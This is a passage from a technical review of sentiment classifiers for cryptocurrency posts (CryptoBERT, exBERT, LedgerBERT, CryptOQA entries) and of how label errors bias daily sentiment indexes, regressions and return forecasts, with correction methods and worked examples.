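Kulakowski and Frasincar's *Sentiment Classification of Cryptocurrency-Related Social Media Posts* (2023) compares classifiers on 83,257 StockTwits posts, about 150 times as many as in Ider's test. The posts discuss the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin, Ethereum and Shiba Inu, and all date from the last two weeks of June 2022. They were written after the posts in the labelled training set, so the test resembles real use, where a classifier has to handle posts newer than its training data.

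CryptoBERT starts from BERTweet, a relative of BERT that was trained on tweets and has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. Kulakowski and Frasincar continued its pretraining on 3.2 million posts from StockTwits, Telegram, Twitter and Reddit. They then fine-tuned CryptoBERT and three other models on the same 373,353 labelled posts, divided equally among bullish, neutral and bearish. They also trained "XL" versions of the two best models on about 2 million labelled posts. The table gives accuracy in percent, including results on the 11,984 test posts that contain emojis.

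| Model | Vocabulary | All test posts | Posts with emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT's | 53.66 | 55.04 |
| FinBERT | BERT's | 52.74 | 54.06 |
| BERTweet | BERTweet's | 55.29 | 60.03 |
| CryptoBERT | BERTweet's | 55.60 | 60.31 |
| BERTweet XL | BERTweet's | 58.07 | 62.52 |
| CryptoBERT XL | BERTweet's | 58.49 | 62.35 |

CryptoBERT and BERTweet split words identically, so the difference between their scores measures only the effect of continued pretraining. That difference is 0.31 points on the full test set, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.34 points, not counting variation between training runs. For the XL versions, CryptoBERT leads by 0.42 points on all posts and trails by 0.17 points on posts with emojis.

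Even these small gains may overstate CryptoBERT's advantage. Kulakowski and Frasincar used their whole collection for continued pretraining, and its StockTwits posts run to the end of June 2022. The pretraining text therefore seems to include the test posts, though without their labels.

Continued pretraining helped much more with financial sentences in Yang and colleagues' experiments than with these posts. One likely reason is that BERTweet had already learned the style of social media from tweets. Another is that fine-tuning on more than 370,000 labelled posts can by itself teach a model how people use "hodl" or "bearish".

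The XL training set raised accuracy by 2.8 points for BERTweet and 2.9 for CryptoBERT, about nine times the gain from continued pretraining. It contains no new bearish posts. Kulakowski and Frasincar had only 124,451 and repeated them to match the number of bullish posts, 676,701. The improvement must therefore come from the additional bullish and neutral posts, the repetition, or both.

FinBERT did slightly worse than plain BERT, although it was trained on financial news. The two models split every word the same way, so splitting can't explain the difference. Kulakowski and Frasincar attribute it to differences between the language of finance and that of cryptocurrency investors. BERTweet's lead of 1.6 points over BERT is harder to interpret, because the two differ in vocabulary, training text and training method.

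### Neutral posts that are not neutral

All these accuracies are low for a three-label task with so much training data, probably in large part because of how the posts were labeled. StockTwits users can mark a post as bullish or bearish, and Kulakowski and Frasincar counted every unmarked post as neutral. An enthusiastic post about a coin is therefore labeled neutral if its writer didn't mark it.

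Bucci's *Sentiment-Informed Price Prediction in Algorithmic Trading*, a thesis from the Politecnico di Milano for the academic year 2024–25, gives examples from the emoji part of this dataset. One post containing "skip the moon and go to mars" is labelled neutral, though it is plainly bullish on a cryptocurrency forum, where "to the moon" refers to a rising price. To predict such labels, the classifier has to guess whether the writer clicked a button, and no vocabulary can help much with that. Always answering "neutral" would give 45% accuracy on the full test set, only about 10 percentage points less than CryptoBERT.

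The cleaning also limits what the test can show about splitting. Kulakowski and Frasincar removed cashtags and hashtags, such as "$btc" and "#ethereum". If they removed the whole tag, not just the symbol, many of the words that BERT splits never reached the classifiers. They also deleted posts of fewer than four words, in which a single slang term is most likely to decide the polarity.

As a next step, Kulakowski and Frasincar suggest training a model from scratch with its own cryptocurrency vocabulary. Their results give little reason to expect a large gain while the neutral labels remain so unreliable.

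### Posts with emojis

The results on posts with emojis are more informative about the models' vocabularies. BERT and FinBERT scored 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on these posts than on the full test set, while BERTweet and CryptoBERT scored 4.7 points higher. BERTweet's lead over BERT grew from 1.6 points to 5.0.

The tokenizers of BERT and FinBERT replace most emojis with the unknown token. This probably explains part of the performance gap between these models and BERTweet. It is also the clearest sign in these comparisons that missing vocabulary harms sentiment classification, though the harm comes from losing emojis rather than from splitting words. Posts with emojis may also resemble tweets more than other posts do, which would favour BERTweet for a different reason.

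Emojis carry information about polarity. Kulakowski and Frasincar scored about 300 emojis and labelled each post by adding up the scores of its emojis, ignoring the words. This gave 48.8% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for always answering "bullish". Adding scores for more than 23,000 pairs of emojis did not help.

Bucci tried to repair the vocabulary by adding 1,219 emojis to FinBERT as new tokens. The method, called exBERT, also adds a second, trainable module beside each of the model's layers. For an input *H*, a layer's output becomes

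output = *w* × original layer(*H*) + (1 − *w*) × new module(*H*)

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns to calculate from *H*. If *w* is 0.8, the original layer contributes 80% of the result. This keeps FinBERT's earlier training intact while the new module learns about emojis. It also adds 87 million parameters to the original 109 million.

Bucci first trained only the new parts, using StockTwits posts about a fund that tracks the S&P 500. During this training, Bucci hid 80% of the emojis and 15% of the other tokens to focus the training on emojis. Bucci then fine-tuned the extended model on 21,930 labelled cryptocurrency posts and repeated the procedure with a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets. The test used the same 11,984 posts as Kulakowski and Frasincar's emoji test.

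| Model | Emoji tokens | Fine-tuned on cryptocurrency posts | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | no | no | 24.4% | 0.202 |
| FinBERT | yes | yes | 35.1% | 0.344 |
| FinBERT | no | yes | 39.4% | 0.371 |
| RoBERTa | no | no | 37.3% | 0.367 |
| RoBERTa | yes | yes | 45.1% | 0.383 |

Bucci concludes that the extension improves accuracy by about 10 points. But the extended models, unlike those in the first and fourth rows, had also trained on labelled cryptocurrency posts. When Bucci fine-tuned FinBERT on the same posts without emoji tokens, it scored 4.3 points higher than the extended version. The improvement therefore seems to come from the labelled posts, and the new tokens and modules may have made FinBERT worse.

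One possible cause is the large number of new parameters. In Bucci's training records, the extended FinBERT began to overfit as soon as all its layers could change. Adding new tokens without extra modules might have worked better.

RoBERTa's macro F1 rose by only 0.016, and this gain could also come entirely from the labelled posts, because Bucci did not fine-tune RoBERTa without the extension. RoBERTa needs emoji tokens less than FinBERT does, because it can already represent any emoji. On a second test, with posts about the S&P 500 fund, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 29.4% after the extension, though that test had no neutral posts, so every "neutral" answer counted as an error.

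Kulakowski and Frasincar's FinBERT had no emoji tokens either and scored 54.1% on the same cryptocurrency posts. They had fine-tuned it on 17 times as many labelled posts as Bucci used. The two studies also trained their models differently, but the gap of almost 15 points is far more than Bucci's new tokens could plausibly have added.

Bucci also asked mathematics students in Milan to label 100 of the posts. Individual answers were right 42% of the time, and the most common answer for each post was right 49% of the time. With so few posts, the 49% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. The students could see every emoji and read every word whole but still did badly, which again suggests that the labels are the main obstacle.

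### LedgerBERT on cryptocurrency news

LedgerBERT, a newer model, was trained on much more cryptocurrency text. In *DLT-Corpus*, Hernandez Cruz, Devine and colleagues (2026) collected almost 3 billion tokens about blockchains and similar technologies, with 44% from patents, 38% from tweets and 19% from scientific papers. They created LedgerBERT by continuing the pretraining of SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, on this collection.

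Hernandez Cruz and colleagues tested it on two tasks. The first was to find the names of platforms, technical concepts and similar items in scientific papers about blockchains. The second was to classify 23,301 cryptocurrency news items, each a headline with a short description. The news items come from CryptoPanic, where readers vote on whether a story is bullish or bearish. They labelled the items by their vote scores, with the lowest quarter as negative, the middle half as neutral and the highest quarter as positive.

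| Model | Finding names (F1) | News sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.243 | 0.577 |
| SciBERT | 0.289 | 0.591 |
| LedgerBERT | 0.299 | 0.590 |

Hernandez Cruz and colleagues emphasise that LedgerBERT's F1 for finding names is 23% higher than BERT's. Most of that improvement came from starting with SciBERT, whose F1 was already 0.046 higher than BERT's, and the new training added 0.010. ModernBERT, a more recent general model, scored only 0.209, so newer training text doesn't guarantee a better result.

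LedgerBERT's extra training made no difference to sentiment classification. SciBERT and LedgerBERT share a vocabulary, so they split words into the same pieces, but LedgerBERT had seen those pieces far more often in cryptocurrency text. If unfamiliar words were the main cause of errors on these headlines, its score should have risen. The comparison doesn't test the effect of splitting, because both models received the words in pieces.

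This comparison warrants caution. The collection contains no news articles, because of copyright, so Hernandez Cruz and colleagues used the sentiment task mainly to check that LedgerBERT had not lost general abilities. They tested on a tenth of the items, about 2,330. If the scores are accuracies, the margin of error is about 2 points, enough to cover BERT's deficit as well. Votes are also an indirect measure of what a headline expresses, since readers may vote on how they expect the price to react, which the words alone don't reveal.

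### Language models and the CryptOQA competition

Large language models should split fewer cryptocurrency words than BERT does. CryptOQA, a competition at the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation (FIRE) in December 2025, included one such model. *Overview of CryptOQA* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues) describes entries from five teams. The competition is also on the programme for FIRE 2026.

The teams had to sort posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in three steps. They first classified each post as noise, objective or subjective. They then divided the subjective posts into positive, negative and neutral. Finally, they divided the neutral posts into questions, advertisements and other types. The organisers supplied 14,288 labelled posts for training and 1,500 for testing. Only 736 of the training posts were positive and 2,062 negative, so telling positive posts from negative ones is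 a small part of the task.

The table shows macro F1 for four of the teams. The last column is the mean of the three platform scores. Kumar and colleagues report lower averages for Gemma (0.603) and the recurrent network (0.522), which don't match their platform scores.

| Model | Reddit | Twitter | YouTube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoBERT | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 0.610 | 0.558 | 0.707 | 0.625 |
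| Recurrent network with ready-made word vectors | 0.474 | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.555 |
| BERT | 0.288 | 0.323 | 0.139 | 0.250 |

Google's Gemma matched the CryptoBERT entry even though the team fine-tuned only its last block of layers, some smaller components and a new classification layer. Gemma's vocabulary is about eight times as large as BERT's, which may have helped, as may its much larger training text. The model has one billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, so this result is weak evidence of how the leading models would do.

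The fifth team, Kannan and Renjit, received a perfect official score of 1.0 on every platform for the system described in *Transformer-Based Multi-Task Text Classification of Cryptocurrency Social Media Text with DeBERTaV3-Small*. In their own checks on 1,429 labelled posts, the system had reached macro F1 scores of 0.78, 0.64 and 0.41 for the three steps. They take the official result as a sign that the system generalises exceptionally well, but it is more likely that the test posts overlapped with the training data or that the scoring went wrong.

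The CryptoBERT team also tested BERT in the same system. In *Exploring Crypto Narratives*, Hegde, Coelho and Tewari report that CryptoBERT did better and call such improvements significant. The scores they list for each platform and step average 0.625 for CryptoBERT and 0.618 for BERT. In the step that sorts posts by polarity, CryptoBERT scored higher on Reddit (0.593 against 0.524) but slightly lower on Twitter and YouTube.

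It is also unclear which CryptoBERT they used. They describe it as an adaptation of BERT and loaded both models with BERT's tokenizer software, but Kulakowski and Frasincar's CryptoBERT uses BERTweet's vocabulary. If their CryptoBERT has BERT's vocabulary, both models received the same pieces, and splitting did not cause the small difference between them.

The BERT entry in the table comes from *Transformer based Opinion Classification of Cryptocurrency Posts*, by Mahibha, Robert and colleagues. They used the standard BERT model that ignores capitals and scored 0.250, while Hegde and colleagues' BERT scored 0.618 on the same task. Mahibha and colleagues' system returned no labels for the third step. How a team builds and trains its classifier can thus affect the score far more than adding tokens, which gained Ider three points.

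None of these papers links errors to word splitting. Kumar and colleagues list slang, abbreviations and new technical terms among the difficulties, but don't measure their effect. Mahibha and colleagues attribute errors to their model's failure to generalise to the finer categories and to differences in style between platforms. Kannan and Renjit attribute their weak results on Twitter to short, noisy posts and to categories with few examples. Any of the teams could have compared error rates on posts with many and few split words, but split words also tend to be rare, so a difference might reflect rarity rather than splitting.

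## From misread posts to a daily sentiment index

Few researchers need the label of any single post. They count a day's labels, turn the counts into a sentiment index and compare the index with prices. Ider and Lessmann use this formula:

index = (positive posts − negative posts) / all posts

A day with 50 positive, 30 neutral and 20 negative posts has an index of 0.30. The index ranges from −1 to 1. Some researchers instead use the ratio of positive to negative posts, or its logarithm.

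Some of the classifier's errors cancel out in the daily index, because a positive post misread as negative can offset a negative post misread as positive. The remaining error depends on which mistakes the classifier makes and whether it makes them at the same rate every day.

### How label errors pass into the index

Ider and Lessmann labelled their posts by a vote among four classifiers, one of which had the twelve added cryptocurrency tokens. The table compares the vote with the human labels, as percentages of all hand-labelled texts.

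| Human label | Called positive | Called neutral | Called negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 35 | 11 | 3.5 | 49.5 |
| Neutral | 7.2 | 20 | 4.3 | 31.5 |
| Negative | 1.3 | 3 | 15 | 19.3 |

The human labels give an index of about 0.30. The vote called 43.5% of the texts positive and 22.8% negative, which gives about 0.21.

Dividing each row by its total shows what would happen on days with a different mix of posts. The vote called 71% of the positive texts positive and 7% negative, so a positive text adds 0.71 − 0.07 = 0.64 on average, when it should add 1. A neutral text adds 0.09 instead of 0, and a negative one −0.71 instead of −1. If *p*, *u* and *n* are the true shares of positive, neutral and negative posts, then

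measured index = 0.64*p* + 0.09*u* − 0.71*n*

The three shares add up to 1, so this is roughly the same as

measured index = 0.09 + 0.67 × true index − 0.13 × (*p* + *n*)

The measured index therefore moves about two-thirds as much as the true one. The last term is small and depends on the share of posts that express an opinion. If that share doubled from 40% to 80% and the true index stayed the same, the measured index would fall by only 0.05.

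Constant error rates thus mostly shift and rescale the index, which does little harm to a forecast. A regression can make up for a compressed index with a coefficient 1.5 times as large. Ider and Lessmann also standardised their features before fitting the forecasting models, which removes any constant shift or scale.

Chance still matters on days with few posts. At the error rates above, mislabelling alone would typically move the index up or down by about 0.13 on a day with 20 texts, but by only 0.02 on a day with 1,000. Ider and Lessmann had about 20 news articles per day for each currency, so their news index was probably noisy.

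These error rates come from the small hand-labelled test set, which Ider and Lessmann filled largely with texts on which the classifiers disagreed, so the vote is probably more accurate on ordinary posts. The equation shows how misclassified posts affect an index, but its coefficients aren't suitable for correcting a real one.

### A false movement, with invented numbers

Error rates that change are more dangerous. Suppose a new coin called "zorbium" appears and the classifier handles its name badly. A positive post about zorbium adds only 0.30 to the count, a neutral one adds 0 and a negative one subtracts 0.70. Suppose also that posts about every coin are always 50% positive, 30% neutral and 20% negative, so the mood never changes.

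Posts about the older coins then have a measured index of 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.3 − 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.205. Posts about zorbium have 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.01. The index for the whole forum depends on how much people talk about zorbium:

| Share of posts about zorbium | True index | Measured index |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

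The measured index falls by more than half although nobody has changed their mind. If people talk about zorbium because prices are rising, the index will fall as prices rise, and a regression will show a negative relationship between sentiment and price that does not exist. Anyone comparing coins would also wrongly conclude that zorbium's holders are gloomier than holders of other coins.

The classifier could handle "zorbium" badly because the tokenizer splits the name, because the name is unfamiliar, or both. The list of twelve tokens to add includes "bitcoin" and "ethereum" but no later coin, so if adding them reduces errors, it may do so mainly for established coins and widen the gap between those and newer ones.

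A researcher could measure such gaps by changing only the name in a post. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar test for companies. A language model rates a sentence about financial performance from 1 to 5, once with the company's name in the prompt and once without, and the difference between the scores is the bias. For coins, the researcher could replace "bitcoin" with "zorbium" in a set of posts and count how many labels change.

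Posts about two coins cause a different error. Ider and Lessmann put texts that mention both Bitcoin and Ethereum into both collections, so "selling my ethereum for bitcoin" adds the same label to both indexes. Giving each coin its own label, as in aspect-based sentiment analysis, would avoid this. In *FinEntity*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2023) provide financial news labelled this way and use it in a case study on monitoring cryptocurrency markets.

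### Correcting the shares of each label

If the error rates are known, a researcher can work backwards from the measured shares to the true ones. For two labels, such as positive and not positive, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of non-positive posts that the classifier does not label positive. Ider and Lessmann's vote has a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.83. On a day when the vote labels 60% of posts positive, the corrected share is 0.43 / 0.54, or about 80%.

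Three labels require a set of equations. Suppose the vote calls 30% of a day's posts positive and 40% negative, for a measured index of −0.10. The true shares must then satisfy

0.71*p* + 0.23*u* + 0.07*n* = 0.30

0.07*p* + 0.14*u* + 0.78*n* = 0.40

*p* + *u* + *n* = 1

The solution is about 30% positive, 26% neutral and 44% negative, so the corrected index is −0.14.

In *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, Moreo and Sebastiani (2020) tested this correction on eleven collections of labelled tweets. They drew 5,775 samples of 100 tweets from each collection, varying the share of each label from 0% to 100%. Simply counting the classifier's labels missed the true shares by 11.0 percentage points on average. Solving the equations reduced the error to 8.0 points, and solving them with the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels reduced it to 6.5. Adding up the probabilities without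 any correction was worse than simple counting, with an error of 13.2 points. They used a simple classifier (logistic regression), so the figures for BERT would differ.

Their experiment varied how many tweets of each label a sample contained, but not what kind of tweets they were, so the error rates stayed roughly constant by design. According to *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016), the correction is valid only when error rates stay constant, and most reports on how well it performs come from experiments that guarantee this. The error rates for zorbium differ from those for the older coins, so a correction based on the older coins would make the false fall about one and a half times as large instead of removing it.

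*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a related problem in content moderation. If widely seen posts are harder to label, error rates measured on a convenience sample will be wrong for an estimate that gives those posts more weight. The same would apply to a sentiment index that weights posts by likes or retweets.

The correction also magnifies random error, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Dividing by 0.54 nearly doubles any error in the measured share. For a weak classifier with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.60, the denominator would be 0.15, which would make the error almost seven times as large. Correcting an index therefore requires a reasonably good classifier and a random sample of hand-labelled posts, with fresh samples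 as new coins appear.

### Correcting the regression

Researchers usually build an index to explain or predict something else, such as the next day's return. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, show how errors in an index distort such a regression. In their simplest case, the classifier makes no mistakes, but each day's texts are only a sample. With many days of data, the result approaches

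estimated coefficient = true coefficient × *V* / (*V* + average of 1/*C* × average of θ(1 − θ))

where θ is the true share of positive texts on a day, *V* is the variance of θ across days and *C* is the number of texts per day. Suppose the true share averages 50% and typically varies by 10 percentage points, so that *V* is 0.01. With 20 articles a day, the estimated coefficient would be only 45% of the true one. With 1,000 posts a day, it would be 98%.

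Misclassification also biases regressions that use the predicted labels. Battaglia and colleagues find that the usual confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre, so a researcher can be confident in a wrong estimate. They tested this on job advertisements that a highly accurate language model had labelled as remote or not, and estimated how remote work relates to wages in each occupation. Most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals. They propose either estimating the bias and subtracting it, or estimating the true labels and the regression together in one model.

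Classifier errors can create a false relationship between variables, although many researchers assume they can only hide a real one. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) show this in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, using 448,000 comments from news sites that people had labelled as toxic or not. They compared those labels with the output of Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it too often labelled comments as toxic when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. A regression using Perspective's labels showed a small negative relationship between a comment's likes and its toxicity, which was not detectable with the human labels.

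TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that a classifier is likely to make systematic errors of this kind when people use it outside the setting it was built for. This applies to FinBERT when it labels cryptocurrency posts, because it was trained on financial news. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that had used text classifiers, and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall but only one corrected its results for misclassification. They tested four correction methods in simulations, and only their own handled systematic errors in the outcome as well as in the explanatory variable. That method requires a sample of hand-labelled texts.

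A newer method needs no hand labels. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, split the data at random, measure the same thing separately in each part, and use one measurement as an instrument for the other. For a sentiment index, this could mean randomly splitting each day's posts in half and calculating an index from each half. The true mood affects both indexes, while their random errors differ, so what they share is a better guide to the mood. When Canen and Enamorado reanalysed a study of speeches in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects grew by 50% to 100%.

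This method would help with the noise in an index built from 20 articles a day, but not with zorbium, because the classifier would misread the name in both halves. Canen and Enamorado assume that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which they acknowledge may often be false.

### Other indexes for cryptocurrencies

An index does not have to come from a model that splits words. Chen and colleagues gave each term in their StockTwits word list a weight based on the messages that users had labelled themselves:

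weight = (*f*_bullish − *f*_bearish) / (*f*_bullish + *f*_bearish)

Here *f*_bullish is the number of times the term occurs in bullish messages divided by the total number of terms in those messages, and *f*_bearish is the same for bearish ones. A message's score is the average weight of its terms, and the daily index is the average score of the day's messages. The rocket emoji has a weight of 0.97, "hodl" 0.32, "dump" −0.75 and "shitcoin" −0.88.

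"Binance" has a weight of 0.61, almost twice that of "hodl", because it occurred mostly in bullish messages. This weight makes a worried message about the exchange score much more bullish than it should. Errors tied to specific names can therefore arise even when no words are split.

The cryptocurrency list correctly labelled 86% of the messages that contained at least one of its terms. An existing list for social media reached 72%, and Loughran and McDonald's financial list 54%. However, labelling every message "bullish" would have been right about 82% of the time. The social media list correctly labelled 80% of bearish messages, against 70% for the cryptocurrency list, but did much worse on bullish ones.

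As a result, the average daily index for the same messages was 0.22 with the cryptocurrency list and −0.04 with the social media list. But the two indexes had a correlation of 0.83, so they mostly rose and fell together. One would expect this if each list produced its own errors at a fairly steady rate. The financial list, which recognised terms in only 22% of messages, produced an index whose correlation with the cryptocurrency index was just 0.37.

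Chen and colleagues found that the effect of optimism on prices persisted during the 2017 bubble but reversed after the collapse. A model fitted in one period could therefore predict the wrong direction in the next, even with a perfect sentiment index. A trading strategy based on their sentiment index earned an average of 0.28% a day, compared with 0.19% for a broad index of cryptocurrency prices.

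Nasekin and Chen also studied StockTwits in their 2020 article *Deep learning-based cryptocurrency sentiment construction*. They built a sentiment index from 1.22 million messages using recurrent neural networks, an older type of model that processes text word by word and uses a vector for each word. The index helped predict the cryptocurrency market's returns and volatility in predictive regressions, which relate today's index to later market movements.

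The accepted manuscript of this study describes recurrent networks, not BERT, so the study is not evidence that adding tokens improves BERT. Ider and Lessmann, however, describe it as using BERT with added domain tokens and cite it as evidence that such sentiment helps predict returns.

### Whether the index improved return forecasts

Ider and Lessmann tested their index by predicting the next day's return for Bitcoin and Ethereum. They trained the forecasting models on data from August 2019 to July 2021 and tested them on the following 199 days. Some models predicted only whether the price would rise or fall, while others predicted the size of the return, which Ider and Lessmann then converted to a rise or a fall. They trained every model twice, once with all the features and once without the six sentiment features. These six were an index and a count of texts for each of news, Twitter and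 Reddit.

They also simulated trading. Each model started with $1,000, bought when it predicted a rise, sold when it predicted a fall, and paid a 0.2% fee per trade. The table shows the average accuracy and amount of money after 60 days.

| Currency and type of model | Accuracy with sentiment | Accuracy without | Money with sentiment | Money without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, rise or fall | 50.2% | 51.4% | $990 | $962 |
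| Bitcoin, size of return | 52.9% | 52.3% | $1,058 | $1,033 |
| Ethereum, rise or fall | 51.3% | 52.6% | $1,057 | $1,060 |
| Ethereum, size of return | 53.0% | 52.4% | $1,073 | $1,040 |

Sentiment lowered accuracy in two rows and raised it in the other two. The differences amount to one to three days out of 199, and a single model's accuracy over those days has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The trading results look better, with gains of $24 to $33 in three rows and a loss of $3 in the fourth.

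Buying and holding would have left an average of $1,017 with Bitcoin and $1,056 with Ethereum. Sentiment raised the share of models that beat holding in three of the four groups, most clearly from 19% to 62% for the Bitcoin models that predicted a rise or a fall. In the fourth group, the Ethereum models that predicted the size of the return, sentiment lowered the share from 85% to 54%. Hardly any model beat holding by a statistically significant margin.

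All the models beat random trading, which left $805 with Bitcoin and $900 with Ethereum. Random trading is easy to beat, because a random trader buys or sells about every second day and loses roughly 6% to fees over 60 days. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because Ider and Lessmann averaged over 14 heavily overlapping periods of 60 days, and only three such periods fit into 199 days without overlapping.

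They conclude that sentiment improves forecasts across many models, noting that four of the ten best Bitcoin models and six of the ten best Ethereum models used it. But half of all the models used sentiment, so one would expect ten of these twenty to use it even if it made no difference. They also show that the other features can't reproduce the sentiment indexes, but those features couldn't reproduce random noise either.

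Results from newer models are mixed too. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) used a large language model to measure sentiment about shares popular on internet forums. Bullishness alone did not significantly predict the next day's return for any share. A composite index was a significant predictor for one share, AMC, where it explained 8% of the variation in returns, but most predictions of direction were close to chance. Liu, Mahanti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cryptocurrency Sentiment Analysis with Multimodal Features*, report that combining sentiment from TikTok videos and Twitter posts improved cryptocurrency forecasts by up to 20%, though the gain may come more from the additional source than from better labels.

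Even a clear improvement in Ider and Lessmann's forecasts would not have shown that added tokens help. They calculated the index only from the vote of four classifiers, only one of which had the twelve added tokens, and they compared forecasting models that used this index with models that didn't. To test the tokens, they would have needed to calculate one index with BERT-Context and another with BERT-Unfrozen, and give each to the same forecasting models.
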